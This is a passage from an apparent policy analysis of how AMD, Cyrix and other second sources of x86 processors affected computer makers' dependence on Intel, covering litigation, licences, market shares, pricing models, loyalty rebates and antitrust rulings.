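The arbitrator also found that AMD had acted in bad faith over a flawed part it gave Intel, and criticised it for demanding valuable chips when it had nothing to offer in return. He thought AMD had waited too long, too. It had guessed by mid-1985 that Intel would not take its designs, so it should have gone to arbitration then, or begun working out how to make its own 386 as soon as the chip was available in July 1986. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that Intel's deception worked for about two years.

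AMD had asked for $2.2 billion, but the award of February 1992 gave it about $15 million, none of it for the 386. Phelps, the arbitrator, put AMD's lost profits on the 386 at $268 million but refused to award them because he blamed AMD's own inertia for the loss. He awarded AMD one dollar, plus a licence, for Intel's bad faith over the chip.

The $15 million was for Intel's failures over chips that AMD already had the right to make. Intel had supplied updates to the 286 late and not in proper form, and had not handed over the manufacturing data for the 8087, a math coprocessor. A licensed second source therefore needed Intel's cooperation even for current products, to keep up with each correction and improvement.

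### Rights to a chip, without the design

The licence covered any Intel patents, copyrights or trade secrets in the 386 that AMD had by then developed for itself. Phelps did not decide whether the chip contained any. He wanted to stop Intel suing AMD over it. Intel called this a "holy-water license", since it blessed AMD's chip without handing over Intel's. It differed in several ways from what AMD had hoped to earn under the contract:

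| | Second-source rights under the 1982 agreement | The 1992 award |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Intel's 386 | AMD's own 386 |
| Intel's manufacturing data | Included | Not included |
| Royalties to Intel | Yes | None |
| Right to have another firm make it | No, according to the appeal court | Yes |

By 1992 AMD had little use for Intel's design. Slater thought AMD's chip was as good as Intel's and in some respects better. In 1986 the design would have been useful, because AMD had no 386 of its own and could not have made one with permission alone. A computer maker worried about supply that year needed AMD to have Intel's manufacturing data and a working production line.

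A trial court confirmed AMD's 386 licence, but in June 1993 the Court of Appeal struck it out because it gave AMD rights that the contract could not have given. The ruling left AMD, by then the leading seller of 386 chips, open to a claim for Intel's lost profits. Intel's lawyers had put these at $600 million and now thought they would be higher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Revokes AMD Rights to 386 Technology*.

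On 30 December 1994 the state supreme court restored the licence by four votes to three. The majority held that an arbitrator's remedy must be rationally related to the contract and the breach, but need not match what the contract would have provided. Intel and AMD settled twelve days later, ending seven disputes by AMD's count, several of them about microcode.

Under the settlement described in Microprocessor Report's *Intel, AMD End Legal Feud* (1995), AMD agreed to pay $58 million for copying one part of the 486's microcode, and Intel agreed to pay the $18 million it owed from the arbitration. AMD could keep making its 386 and 486 chips without paying royalties, but outside foundries could make no more than a fifth of its 486 chips unless those chips contained independently written microcode.

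*A Pyrrhic Victory for Intel, AMD* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) put the cost of the fight at more than $100 million, more than twice the net payment of $40 million. Sanders said the greater harm was to AMD's factories. Lenders had been reluctant to finance new ones while Intel's claims were unresolved, so AMD could not make enough chips to meet demand. He estimated that AMD's sales would otherwise have been about $3 billion instead of $2 billion. He had good reason to exaggerate, but lenders would naturally hesitate to finance a factory whose main product a court might ban. Slater had suggested in 1992 that the litigation could be worth its cost to Intel if it delayed AMD and made customers wary.

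The final ruling came more than nine years after the 386's launch, when newer chips had largely replaced it. AMD had been able to get each new processor only if Intel accepted AMD's designs in exchange. When Intel stopped accepting them, AMD could sue, but the computer makers who had counted on a second source had no part in the case and received nothing from it. To protect them, the contract would have had to require Intel to hand over each successor by a fixed date, with a penalty that took effect while the chip was still worth making. The settlement gave AMD no rights to the Pentium, which Intel had been selling since 1993, or to its planned successor, the P6.

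## Compatible rivals without Intel's help: PC clones, Cyrix and AMD's own designs

When AMD and Intel settled in January 1995, Intel had been competing for almost four years with x86 processors it had tried to keep off the market. Their makers had customers because other companies had already cloned the IBM PC, and every clone needed an x86 chip.

### Copying the computer

IBM built the PC mostly from parts that anyone could buy. A company that wanted to copy it also needed an operating system and a BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine and passes requests between software and hardware. Microsoft supplied the operating system and was free under its agreement with IBM to sell its own version, MS-DOS, to other computer makers, so the BIOS was the only part that belonged exclusively to IBM.

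Copyright protects a program's code but not its function. Other companies therefore rewrote the BIOS using the clean-room method, in which one group studies the original and writes a description of everything it does. A second group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. In June 1982 Columbia Data Products sold the first PC clone made this way, and Compaq announced its own that November. IBM did not challenge Compaq, but it threatened to sue several other makers, including Eagle Computer and Corona Data Systems, and they settled.

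A successful PC clone had to match details of IBM's hardware that programmers were never supposed to use. Many PC programs would not run on the Tandy 2000, even though it used MS-DOS, because they bypassed MS-DOS and the BIOS to control the PC's hardware directly. Writing straight to the PC's video memory could put text on the screen 5 to 20 times faster, and the best-selling spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, relied on such tricks. Machines that shared only an operating system with the PC soon disappeared.

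Cloning let a customer who disliked IBM's price buy a Compaq instead, but both companies still needed x86 processors and, for most customers, Microsoft's software. If Compaq refused to pay Intel's price, Intel would sell the chips to Compaq's competitors, who would take its sales. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a proprietary design for expansion-card slots. A group of clone makers responded with their own standard, and IBM had no leverage like Intel's to make them use its design.

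This left no computer maker able to press Intel as hard as IBM once had, but it also let a new processor supplier start with smaller companies instead of having to win over IBM. Slater (1993) reported that Cyrix's first processor won several orders from second-tier PC makers.

### Copyright in microcode

AMD had held a licence to Intel's patents since 1976, but it copied Intel's microcode and so risked infringing copyright. Cyrix wrote its own microcode but had no patent licence, so it risked infringing Intel's patents instead.

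The first important ruling on microcode came in a dispute between Intel and the Japanese company NEC. NEC sold the V20 and V30, which did the same work as Intel's 8088 and 8086, and Intel accused it of copying their microcode. NEC replied that microcode was part of the machine rather than a program, and that many of its sequences were too short to be original. A single instruction to move data, for example, might take only five to ten steps. The federal judge rejected both arguments in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (Gray, 1989). He wrote that any poem or novel can also be cut into pieces with little creativity in them, and that Intel's microcode as a whole was original enough. He considered how few ways there were to write each sequence at the next stage, when he compared the two companies' code.

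NEC still won, because Gray found that it had not infringed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*, he also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright in the 8086 and 8088 because some of its licensees had sold the chips without a copyright notice. Intel had therefore lost a legal right as well as sales by licensing other manufacturers. The forfeiture affected only old chips. The more lasting result was that a rival could lawfully make a processor that behaved like Intel's, though Tech Monitor thought the rival would probably need to show that its engineers had not seen Intel's code and that its own code was substantially different.

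AMD did not try to show this for most of its chips, because it believed it had permission to copy. The 1976 agreement let it copy "microcodes contained in INTEL microcomputers and peripheral products". Intel argued that "microcomputers" meant complete circuit boards, not processors. Slater (1992) pointed out in *AMD Loses 287 Microcode Case* that no Intel processor contained microcode in 1976, but that the 8086 and 8087 did by the time the companies extended the agreement in 1982.

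The test case concerned the 287, an arithmetic coprocessor for the 286. In 1992 a jury decided that AMD had not proved its reading of the agreement, and in December the judge blocked AMD from using Intel's microcode in other processors too. AMD had planned to launch its 486 the following month and had already made some. BYTE's *News & Views* (1993) reported that AMD had to postpone the launch because its clean-room microcode was unfinished and would need more rigorous testing.

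In April 1993 the judge threw out the verdict because Intel had withheld evidence, and AMD began shipping the 486s within weeks. A second jury found for AMD in March 1994, after AMD's lawyers showed that Intel itself often used "microcomputer" and "microprocessor" interchangeably. By then AMD's legal fees had reached 4 per cent of its quarterly revenue, according to Slater. For almost two years, whether computer makers could rely on a second supplier of the 486 had depended on the meaning of one word in Intel's contract with AMD.

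AMD lost on a smaller part of the code, used for in-circuit emulation, which lets engineers watch what is happening inside a processor while they look for faults in a computer or its software. Intel sold tools for this, and the 1984 amendment to its contract with AMD was meant to keep AMD out of that business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Intel Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc* (1994) records that AMD copied the 486's microcode bit for bit, including about 250 lines for in-circuit emulation. Some AMD chips used part of this emulation code for a power-saving mode. The court ruled that the amendment had removed AMD's right to the emulation code, and in the 1995 settlement AMD paid for having copied it.

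AMD also agreed not to copy the Pentium's microcode, so after 1995 it had to compete with its own designs. It was already designing one, the K5, to rival the Pentium.

### How Cyrix used other companies' licences

Cyrix designed chips but had no factory, so it hired manufacturers that already had licences from Intel. The licences mattered because Cyrix could not avoid Intel's patents by writing new code, since a patent covers an invention even if someone else develops it independently.

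The legal basis for this is patent exhaustion. When a patent owner sells a patented item, or a licensee sells it within the terms of its licence, the owner has no further patent claim over that item, so the buyer can use or resell it. This is why a shop does not need a patent licence to sell a computer it bought from the manufacturer.

Intel's case against ULSI System Technology tested whether patent exhaustion also protected a company that had designed the chip itself. ULSI designed a coprocessor that competed with Intel's, and Hewlett-Packard made it under a 1983 Intel patent licence that did not limit whose designs it could make. Intel argued that Hewlett-Packard had sold ULSI a manufacturing service, not a chip, so no sale had exhausted the patent. The majority of the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, disagreed in *Intel Corporation v. ULSI System Technology, Inc* (Lourie,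 1993). It found that Hewlett-Packard had sold chips, because the contract set prices and delivery dates for them, and that it did not matter who had designed them.

Judge Plager dissented. Intel and Hewlett-Packard had exchanged patents so that each could develop its own products without being sued by the other, and he thought neither had meant to protect outsiders. In his view, ULSI had bought materials and labour to make a product that was always its own. Intel also had an economic argument, which Slater explained in *Judge Rules SGS-Thomson License Protects Cyrix*: a foundry charged only for processing silicon, so nobody had paid for the value of Intel's invention.

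But Intel could have written a narrower licence. Its licence to Sanyo covered only Sanyo products, so a court had refused to protect chips that Sanyo made for another company. The majority saw no reason to release Intel from the broader licence it had granted Hewlett-Packard. In January 1994, the Supreme Court declined to hear Intel's appeal.

Cyrix's case depended on patent licences held by SGS-Thomson and IBM. SGS-Thomson had acquired its licence by buying Mostek. Mostek had abandoned the 8086, but its licence later helped give computer makers a rival to Intel. IBM's 1989 licence let it make chips and sell them to others, whereas its 1983 right had only let it make Intel's processors for its own computers.

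Intel argued that the phrase "IBM Licensed Products" in the 1989 agreement meant products IBM had designed. The Federal Circuit rejected this reading in *Cyrix Corporation v. Intel Corporation* (Lourie, 1996) because the agreement defined those products broadly enough to include any integrated circuit. The court also held that SGS-Thomson could use its have-made right to sell Cyrix chips made by an Italian affiliate that had no licence of its own. SGS-Thomson had ordered those chips because its Texas factory could not meet Cyrix's demand.

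The court said, however, that the arrangement would have been a sham if Cyrix had made the chips itself, sold them to SGS-Thomson and bought them back. This protection therefore covered Cyrix only while another company manufactured its chips. A factory of its own would have given buyers another source of production but exposed Cyrix to Intel's patents.

Cyrix's executives believed that 10 to 20 companies held suitable licences, but a licensed manufacturer did not necessarily have spare capacity or want the work. Microprocessor Report (1997) noted that by June 1997 Cyrix was using only IBM and SGS-Thomson, and that SGS-Thomson had not made any chips for it recently. Computer makers who bought from Cyrix to avoid depending on Intel were therefore depending largely on IBM's factories.

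United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese company that sold its own 486, had less success. Intel sued the company and its distributors in four countries, and in January 1996 United Microelectronics agreed to stop selling the chip. By then it was giving up less business, because its 486s were slow and demand for 486s was falling quickly.

### Pressure on the buyers

Intel also tried to collect royalties from computer makers. One of its patents covered the 386's method of managing memory, and some of the patent's claims described a processor connected to memory that held the tables this method needed. Intel argued that a PC running Windows infringed those claims unless its maker had a licence. Makers that bought their processors from Intel got a licence automatically, but Intel wanted those that used other suppliers' processors to pay 1 per cent of the price of the whole computer.

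The royalty was large compared with the price of a processor. On a hypothetical $2,000 computer with a $100 processor, it would be $20, so a rival would have to charge $80 to match a $100 chip from Intel. A Cyrix executive told Microprocessor Report that one customer had cancelled a notebook design because of Intel's royalty demand (*Intel Seeking Royalties From System Makers*).

In January 1994 a Texas court ended the threat to Cyrix's customers by ruling that they had an implied licence, since nobody can use a processor without connecting it to memory. A jury then began to hear Cyrix's claims that the patent was invalid and that Intel had broken antitrust law. Slater reported that Intel settled after a week, paying Cyrix $5 million at once and promising another $5 million unless Intel won an appeal on the licensing question. In 2008 the Supreme Court applied patent exhaustion to a similar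 dispute, in which LG demanded payment from computer makers that used Intel parts useful only inside a larger system.

AMD complained of similar pressure in 1992, claiming that Intel was telling customers in Taiwan that AMD's 386 was illegal and that American customs officers might seize computers containing it. Intel denied this. The judge refused AMD an injunction but made Intel promise to give 48 hours' notice before any customs action. A computer maker choosing a rival's chip had to consider its own legal risk as well as the chip's price and quality. A government that wanted buyers to use a second supplier might therefore need to protect them from patent lawsuits over that supplier's chips.

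### What a processor has to copy

The court in the 486 case said that a compatible chip must do what the original's data sheet specifies but need not be identical. Computer makers needed more than that. A program may depend on the value that Intel's chip happens to produce for bits the data sheet leaves undefined, on how long an instruction takes, or on a feature that Intel never published. When the NextStep operating system had trouble on Cyrix's early processors, technically minded users suggested all of these as possible causes, and also that NextStep's maker had tested a faulty early sample. Clone makers had faced a similar difficulty with programs that bypassed MS-DOS.

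No practical test could run every program in every combination, so buyers also looked at where the design had come from. Copying Intel's microcode therefore gave AMD a selling point as well as saving it work. Slater thought the cost of rewriting the 486's microcode was small relative to the market, but that customers would be harder to convince that the result was compatible. AMD did use clean-room microcode in its 486SX, a cheaper version of the chip. In 1994 a bug that testing had missed turned up in these chips. It appeared only when one make of Unix was imitating certain other operating systems, and it was minor enough that AMD did not recall them.

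An independent design could still work well. In 1989, a stock analyst told the Los Angeles Times that making one chip work like another without copying the microcode was very difficult. In 1992, Slater judged that Cyrix and another small company, Chips and Technologies, had shown that clean-room microcode could be completely compatible. Carsten disagreed, holding that none of the clones was completely compatible. They may have been applying partly different standards, since a chip can run everything most customers own and still fail on a rare program.

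The processor also had to fit the computer. Its pins had to be in the right places, and its electrical signals had to follow the same rules as Intel's. AMD and Cyrix both chose to fit the 386's socket, but they offered computer makers different things:

| | AMD's Am386 | Cyrix's 486SLC and 486DLC |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Close copy of Intel's 386 | Cyrix's own, with a core similar to the 486's |
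| Microcode | Intel's | Cyrix's own |
| Socket | 386 | 386SX for the SLC, 386DX for the DLC |
| Main advantage | Ran at up to 40 MHz, against 33 MHz for Intel's | Newer core and a small on-chip memory in an older socket |
| Protection from Intel's patents | AMD's own licence | Licences of the companies that made the chips |

Tom's Hardware's *Imitation To Innovation* describes the Am386 as identical to Intel's chip down to the microcode. A computer maker could therefore use it with little testing and get a clock speed about a fifth higher. Cyrix's chips required more trust, but they improved an existing 386 computer more than a higher clock speed could. They were called 486s because their core was similar to the 486's. However, they did not fit the 486's socket and lacked the full 486's built-in floating-point unit, so a company that had designed a computer around Intel's 486 could not simply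 switch to them if Intel ran short. In *Cyrix Joins x86 Fray*, Case and Slater expected the 486SLC to sell mainly for notebooks and cheap desktop computers.

### The 1996 licence

AMD's right to Intel's patents under the 1976 agreement ended in 1995, and AMD needed a new licence to keep selling its own designs. In January 1996 the companies announced a five-year cross-licence, under which AMD would pay royalties it described as "not burdensome". The cross-licence covered all of Intel's patents and some of its copyrights, but no microcode, according to Microprocessor Report's *Intel Rolls Out Pentiums at 150, 166 MHz*.

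The licence also let AMD use MMX, new instructions Intel was adding to x86 for sound, pictures and video. Without permission, AMD might have created a competing set, and software companies would have had to choose one or write code for both. An editorial in Microprocessor Report (1996) argued that Intel now cared more about expanding the PC market than about eliminating rivals, and that it needed some competition to satisfy the Department of Justice. Intel was also planning to spend more than $4 billion that year, largely on factories, and could expect to stay dominant whatever AMD did. The editorial's explanation of Intel's motives is an informed guess, but the breadth of the licence supports it.

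Cyrix was in a weaker position. It had developed its own multimedia instructions, but few software companies were likely to support them once Intel and AMD both used MMX. It could use the MMX patents through its manufacturers but had no licence to the copyrights. Because the copyrights mainly covered the short names programmers use for instructions, Microprocessor Report expected Cyrix to find a way around them, but it still thought Intel and AMD would have a 6-to-12-month lead.

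Intel kept control of its later sockets. AMD could make chips that fitted the same sockets as the P55C, the Pentium with MMX. Starting with the connection used by the Pentium Pro, AMD's processors could be similar to Intel's but not exactly compatible in their pins or signals. Programs would run on both companies' chips, but a computer maker could no longer replace an Intel processor with an AMD one in the same socket.

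Suppose a second circuit board cost $500,000 to design and test, and AMD's processor was $20 cheaper than Intel's. A manufacturer would have to sell 25,000 computers with AMD's chip to recover the cost of the board. A large company might do this easily, while a small one might stay with Intel. The manufacturer would also need the board ready before a shortage began, or it couldn't use AMD's chips in time to help. AMD remained a useful alternative for people buying a new computer, but it was less convenient for manufacturers.

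### AMD's 64-bit extension

Intel was also planning to replace x86. It had worked with Hewlett-Packard to define a new instruction set, IA-64, for 64-bit processors. The first IA-64 processor, then called Merced, would run existing x86 programs, but more slowly than programs written for IA-64. Intel expected to move its whole range to IA-64 eventually, and said it would build and sell all the IA-64 chips itself. If customers had followed, AMD's hard-won right to make x86 processors would have been worth much less.

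AMD instead extended x86 to 64 bits. It began selling its first processor with this extension, now usually called AMD64, in April 2003. Older x86 programs ran on the processor at full speed, so customers could start using 64-bit software without giving up their existing programs. In February 2004 Intel announced that it would add compatible instructions to its own x86 chips, the first time it had followed AMD in a major change to the instruction set.

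A cross-licence that had replaced the 1996 one let Intel do this without a fight over patents. AMD and Intel's *Patent Cross License Agreement* (2001) gave each company rights to patents that the other filed up to the start of 2011. It defined processors to include any chip that could run a substantial part of either company's instruction set. The published copy leaves out the royalty rates and many other terms, but it shows that AMD had to pay Intel royalties, so Intel still had the stronger position in 2001. Once Intel had adopted AMD64, each company was selling processors with instructions that the other had created, so both had reason to keep sharing patent rights. They signed another cross-licence in 2009.

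Under the 2001 agreement, neither AMD nor Intel could transfer or sublicense its rights to a third company, and the agreement covered only the two companies' own products. Either could have another manufacturer make its chips, but that manufacturer could supply them only to the company that ordered them. A new company that wanted to make a current x86 processor would have to license or design around both companies' patents.

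## What AMD and Cyrix changed, and how Intel's sales terms limited them

By 2009 AMD had been selling its own x86 processors for eighteen years. If premise 1 is right that second suppliers reduced computer makers' dependence on Intel, the effect should show in where computer makers bought their chips and what they paid.

### Shares of the market

The early shares in the table come from Halfhill. Those for 1999 to 2009 come from *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, published when it settled a case against Intel. *The Dynamics of Technology Adoption and Vertical Restraints* (Eizenberg, Pechy and Sovinsky, 2017) gives AMD's share of home and business PCs sold in the United States, excluding servers and Apple's computers.

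| Period | Market | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 8088 generation | 8088 | Intel 30% |
| 286 generation | 286 | Intel 65% |
| 386 generation, until March 1991 | 386 | Intel 100% |
| About 1999–2009 | All x86 processors | Intel always above 65% |
| About 1999–2009 | x86 desktops | Intel always above 70% |
| About 1999–2009 | x86 notebooks | Intel always above 80% |
| Start of 2006 | US home and business PCs | AMD about 10% |
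| Early 2007 | US home and business PCs | AMD about 20% |
| 2009 | US home and business PCs | AMD 12.5% |

These figures count different things, so small differences between them mean little. Still, AMD and the other rivals of the 2000s took much less of Intel's business than the other makers of the 8088 had taken. AMD was the leading seller of 386 chips in mid-1993, but Intel's 486 and Pentium were already replacing the 386.

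A supplier with a fifth of the market also offers little protection against a shortage. If Intel makes 80 of every 100 processors and AMD makes the other 20, a fire that halves Intel's output would leave a gap that AMD could fill only by tripling its own. That would require a new factory, which takes years to build, and in the meantime only AMD's existing customers and a minority of Intel's would be safe from the shortage.

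### Prices

A small rival can still hold prices down if customers believe they could buy more from it. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses quarterly prices, sales and speed tests for Intel and AMD processors from 1993 to 2004. Intel's average price tended to rise and fall with its lead in speed (the correlation was 0.66 out of a maximum of 1), and AMD's tended to fall when that lead grew. Intel was furthest ahead after it launched the Pentium, and AMD did not catch up until mid-2000, with the Athlon.

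One would expect that pattern if AMD restrained Intel's prices, but it is weaker evidence for the early 1990s, when AMD and Cyrix first sold 386- and 486-class chips. Processors get cheaper as they age, so competition from AMD would not fully explain a fall in the price of the 386 after March 1991. Intel also released its cheaper 486SX in April 1991, which gave buyers another reason to pay less for a 386.

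Comparing the prices different customers paid in the same years avoids the problem of ageing chips. The FTC alleged that Intel often had to charge competitive prices to companies whose Intel-based PCs competed with AMD-based ones, and that it could charge more where it had eliminated that competition. Intel settled without admitting this, so no judge ruled on the claim.

### The rivals that left

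In 2009 only AMD and VIA Technologies, a small Taiwanese company, still competed with Intel in x86 processors. NexGen, a Californian start-up, had launched a processor in 1994 that did not fit Intel's sockets. AMD agreed to buy NexGen in 1995 and turned NexGen's next design into the K6, which narrowed Intel's lead in 1997. The purchase left computer makers with one fewer supplier but made AMD a stronger one.

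Cyrix sold itself to National Semiconductor, a larger American chipmaker, in 1997. Cyrix's processors were slow at the arithmetic that new 3-D games needed. National sold the Cyrix business to VIA in 1999. That same year, VIA also bought Centaur, which designed cheap processors for the chipmaker IDT. Transmeta sold a few notebook processors and left the market in 2006.

All of these companies had found a way to sell x86 chips lawfully, at least for a time, but they lacked volume. Suppose a new processor costs $200 million to design. A company that sells 50 million of them must recover $4 on each, while a company that sells 2 million must recover $100. It must soon pay for another design as well, because processor performance doubled about every seven quarters between 1993 and 2004. Over those years, AMD spent 20 per cent of its revenue on research and Intel spent 11 per cent.

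### A simulated market without AMD

AMD was already competing with Intel when Goettler and Gordon's data begin, so they could not study a period in which Intel was alone. Instead, they fitted a model of the market to the data and then removed AMD from the model.

In the model, each company sets a price and a research budget every quarter. The more a company spends on research, the more likely its best chip is to improve by a step of about 20 per cent. A company that has fallen behind can improve more easily because it can learn from the leader. Buyers decide whether to upgrade by comparing the new chips with the one they own and with those they expect later. Goettler and Gordon chose values for buyers' tastes and the companies' research ability that made the model's prices and rates of improvement resemble the real ones. They then ran each version of the market 10,000 times, for 300 quarters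 each time.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel and an equal rival | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $147 | $297 |
| Chance each quarter that the best chip improves | 60% | 50% | 62% |
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830 million | $652 million | $1,672 million |
| Total benefit to buyers, after what they pay | $2,978 billion | $3,012 billion | $2,857 billion |

Before rounding, the chance of improvement is 4.2 per cent higher with Intel alone. Buyers would still have been worse off without AMD, by $121 billion in total or about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been roughly 50 per cent higher. The loss roughly equals what buyers gain from one year of processor improvements.

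The faster improvement comes from the way people replace processors. Processors hardly wear out, and 82 per cent of the PCs sold in 2004 were replacements. Even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with the chips its customers already owned, and could sell them another only by making a better one. At the model's average prices and costs, Intel earns about $150 on each sale when AMD is in the market and about $250 when it isn't. Without AMD, an improvement that persuades a million people to upgrade is worth about $250 million to Intel. With AMD in the market, it is worth at most $150 million, and less once some of those people buy from AMD.

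This result depends on most buyers already owning a processor. In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel alone innovates less than two competitors do if enough new customers keep arriving, because it can sell to them without improving on anything they own. Competition also leads to faster improvement in the model when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Both conditions could hold in a young market like AI accelerators, so the 4.2 per cent figure is a poor guide to how a second supplier would affect innovation there.

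The column with an equal rival is more relevant to a policy of strengthening second suppliers. Replacing AMD with a copy of Intel cuts the average price by a quarter, but it also slows improvement, because tougher competition leaves each company less to gain from research. Buyers are only slightly better off than with AMD, since most of their gain from competition came from having even a weaker rival in the market.

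Innovation also depends on how easily the companies can learn from each other. If a laggard could not learn from the leader at all, one of two equal companies would eventually fall too far behind and give up. If it could learn 40 per cent as easily as in the fitted model, the two would innovate 11.2 per cent more than Intel would alone. A rule that made a leading chipmaker share its technology could therefore go too far, but so could a rule that allowed no sharing.

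### When shutting AMD out helps buyers

Goettler and Gordon also simulated a market in which AMD could sell to only some buyers. As they closed more of the market to AMD, Intel's profit margins rose steadily. Innovation rose until half the market was closed, when it was 4.8 per cent faster than with no exclusion. Buyers did best with 40 per cent closed, because faster improvement slightly outweighed higher prices. Beyond that point their benefit shrank, and they eventually became worse off than with no exclusion.

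This result does not justify excluding AMD from 40 per cent of the market, because the gain to buyers was small and the model omits the ways in which exclusion is most likely to do lasting damage. In the model, AMD cannot go out of business, however few buyers it can reach, and neither company runs short of factory space. In reality, AMD had to pay for new factories out of its sales or by borrowing, so losing customers in one year could leave it with too few chips to sell several years later.

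The main result comes from simulating a monopoly in which AMD never existed, so it does not show what would have happened if AMD had closed in, say, 2004. It also depends on the period simulated. Competition from AMD raises the benefit to buyers by 7.1 per cent over 48 quarters, the length of the real data, but by 4.2 per cent over 300. The total benefit to buyers and chipmakers together is 1 per cent higher with Intel alone, because Intel's extra profit exceeds the buyers' loss. Someone who counts Intel's shareholders equally with its customers could therefore conclude that AMD made things slightly worse overall.

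For computer buyers, though, this is good evidence for premise 1 on prices. It has little bearing on supply interruptions, because the model doesn't include any.

### How a discount can keep a rival out

AMD's processors offered much more speed per dollar than Intel's between 2003 and 2005, by the measure that Eizenberg and colleagues use, yet AMD's share of American PCs stayed at around 10 per cent. AMD blamed the terms on which Intel sold to the large PC makers.

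The most disputed of these was the loyalty rebate, a discount that a customer gets only if it buys most or all of its chips from one supplier. Suppose a PC maker needs a million processors. Intel's price is $100 each, with $10 off every chip if the PC maker buys at least 95 per cent of its processors from Intel. If it buys them all from Intel, it pays $90 million.

Now suppose the PC maker wants to buy 200,000 of its chips from AMD. It loses Intel's discount on the other 800,000, which then cost $80 million at the full price. To leave the PC maker no worse off, AMD can charge at most $10 million for its 200,000 chips, or $50 each. Intel's discounted price is $90, so AMD has to undercut it by $40.

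| Chips bought from AMD | Cost of the remaining Intel chips | The most AMD can charge per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $90 million | $0 |
| 200,000 | $80 million | $50 |
| 500,000 | $50 million | $80 |
| 1,000,000 | $0 | $90 |

In general, if Intel's full price is *P*, the discount is *d* and AMD's share of the order is *s*, AMD can charge at most *P* − *d*/*s*. The smaller its share, the lower its price has to be. If AMD could supply the whole million, it would only have to match Intel's $90. But AMD did not have the factories to replace Intel at a large PC maker, and a PC maker trying out a new supplier would start with a small order. The FTC compared such terms to a tax on a rival's growth.

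An ordinary volume discount does not have this effect. If Intel charged $100 for each of the first 800,000 chips and $90 for each one after that, a PC maker that bought 200,000 chips from AMD instead would still pay Intel the same price for the rest, and AMD could win the order at any price below $90.

Loyalty rebates have a reasonable defence. They are price cuts, and PC makers' margins were below 5 per cent, so competition probably led them to pass much of the saving on to consumers. Using only one kind of processor can also simplify a PC maker's production line. And a rival as efficient as Intel could sometimes match the offer. If a chip costs $40 to make, for example, AMD could still profit by selling it at $50. It could not profit if it had to charge $0 to match the rebate, so the defence is weakest when the rival is trying to win a small first order.

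A lump sum from Intel at the end of the year does not make the next computer cheaper to build, so it gives the PC maker less reason to lower its prices. The FTC alleged that Intel designed its arrangements to limit how much of the money would reach consumers.

### The evidence against Intel

AMD sued Intel in Delaware and Japan in 2005. Intel denied every material allegation, and the companies settled in 2009 before any court decided who was right. Much of the evidence became public through regulators. According to Eizenberg and colleagues, Intel's arrangement with Hewlett-Packard (HP) limited AMD to 5 per cent of HP's business PCs. Dell used no AMD processors for years, while Intel paid it as much as $603 million in a single quarter (in 2000 dollars).

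The FTC's complaint also alleged that Intel promised to keep supplying PC makers during a shortage if they bought all or nearly all their processors from it. A PC maker that bought from AMD as insurance could then end up further back in the queue for the Intel chips it still needed for most of its computers.

The FTC also alleged harm unrelated to Intel's sales terms. Intel sold a popular compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into instructions for a processor. The FTC alleged that from 2003 this compiler produced software that ran more slowly than necessary on AMD's chips, and that Intel did not properly disclose this. Several standard speed tests used software built with the compiler, so AMD's processors looked worse than they were. Even if a rival's chip can run all the same programs, their speed may still depend on the original maker's tools.

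In Europe, the case has lasted more than twenty years. It began with AMD's complaints to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The Commission accused Intel of using loyalty rebates and what lawyers called "naked restrictions" between 2002 and 2007. Paul, Weiss' *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market*, a law firm's note, describes these restrictions as obligations on PC makers to delay, limit or stop selling products with AMD processors. The PC makers were HP, Acer and Lenovo.

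| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | The Commission fines Intel €1.06 billion for both kinds of conduct |
| June 2014 | The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejects Intel's appeal |
| September 2017 | The Court of Justice, the higher court, overturns that ruling and sends the case back |
| January 2022 | The General Court annuls the findings on rebates but keeps those on naked restrictions |
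| September 2023 | The Commission fines Intel €376.4 million for the naked restrictions |
| October 2024 | The Court of Justice rejects the Commission's appeal over the rebates |
| December 2025 | The General Court cuts the new fine to €237.1 million |

Intel won on the rebates because the Commission had not adequately proved that they could shut out a rival as efficient as Intel. That failure of proof leaves open whether the rebates held AMD back. The naked restrictions were easier to condemn, because paying a customer to delay a competitor's product does not lower any price. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) explains that, in the latest ruling, the judges reduced the fine because the restrictions affected relatively few computers and some of the restrictions were a year apart. The judges also accepted that the restrictions were part of an overall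 strategy to exclude AMD.

Even if Intel had paid the whole original fine, PC makers would not have regained the chance to buy more from AMD during the years of the restrictions. Those restrictions ended in 2007 at the latest, and the courts were still deciding the penalty eighteen years later.

### Did the restrictions work?

Eizenberg and colleagues tried to measure how much Intel's terms reduced PC makers' use of AMD. They followed American PC product lines from 2002 to 2009 and used case files to count the restrictions Intel placed on each PC maker. Each additional restriction was associated with a fall of about 0.28 percentage points in AMD's share of a product line in the same quarter.

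This effect builds up because about 73 per cent of a change in AMD's share in one quarter is estimated to carry over into the next. A restriction that initially lowers AMD's share by 0.28 percentage points therefore lowers it by about one point in the long run if it stays in place (0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.73)). Some PC makers were under six restrictions at once, and AMD's average share across product lines was only 13 per cent.

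PC makers also tended to use AMD less when other PC makers were under restrictions, by almost the same amount for each restriction. Eizenberg and colleagues think this is because a PC maker must judge whether AMD can deliver in future. If Dell and HP are not buying, AMD earns less and builds fewer factories, which makes it a riskier supplier for everyone else. Consistent with this, PC makers used more AMD chips when AMD had more manufacturing capacity. A buyer that uses a second supplier therefore helps other buyers, and a large buyer that agrees to stay with the leader harms them.

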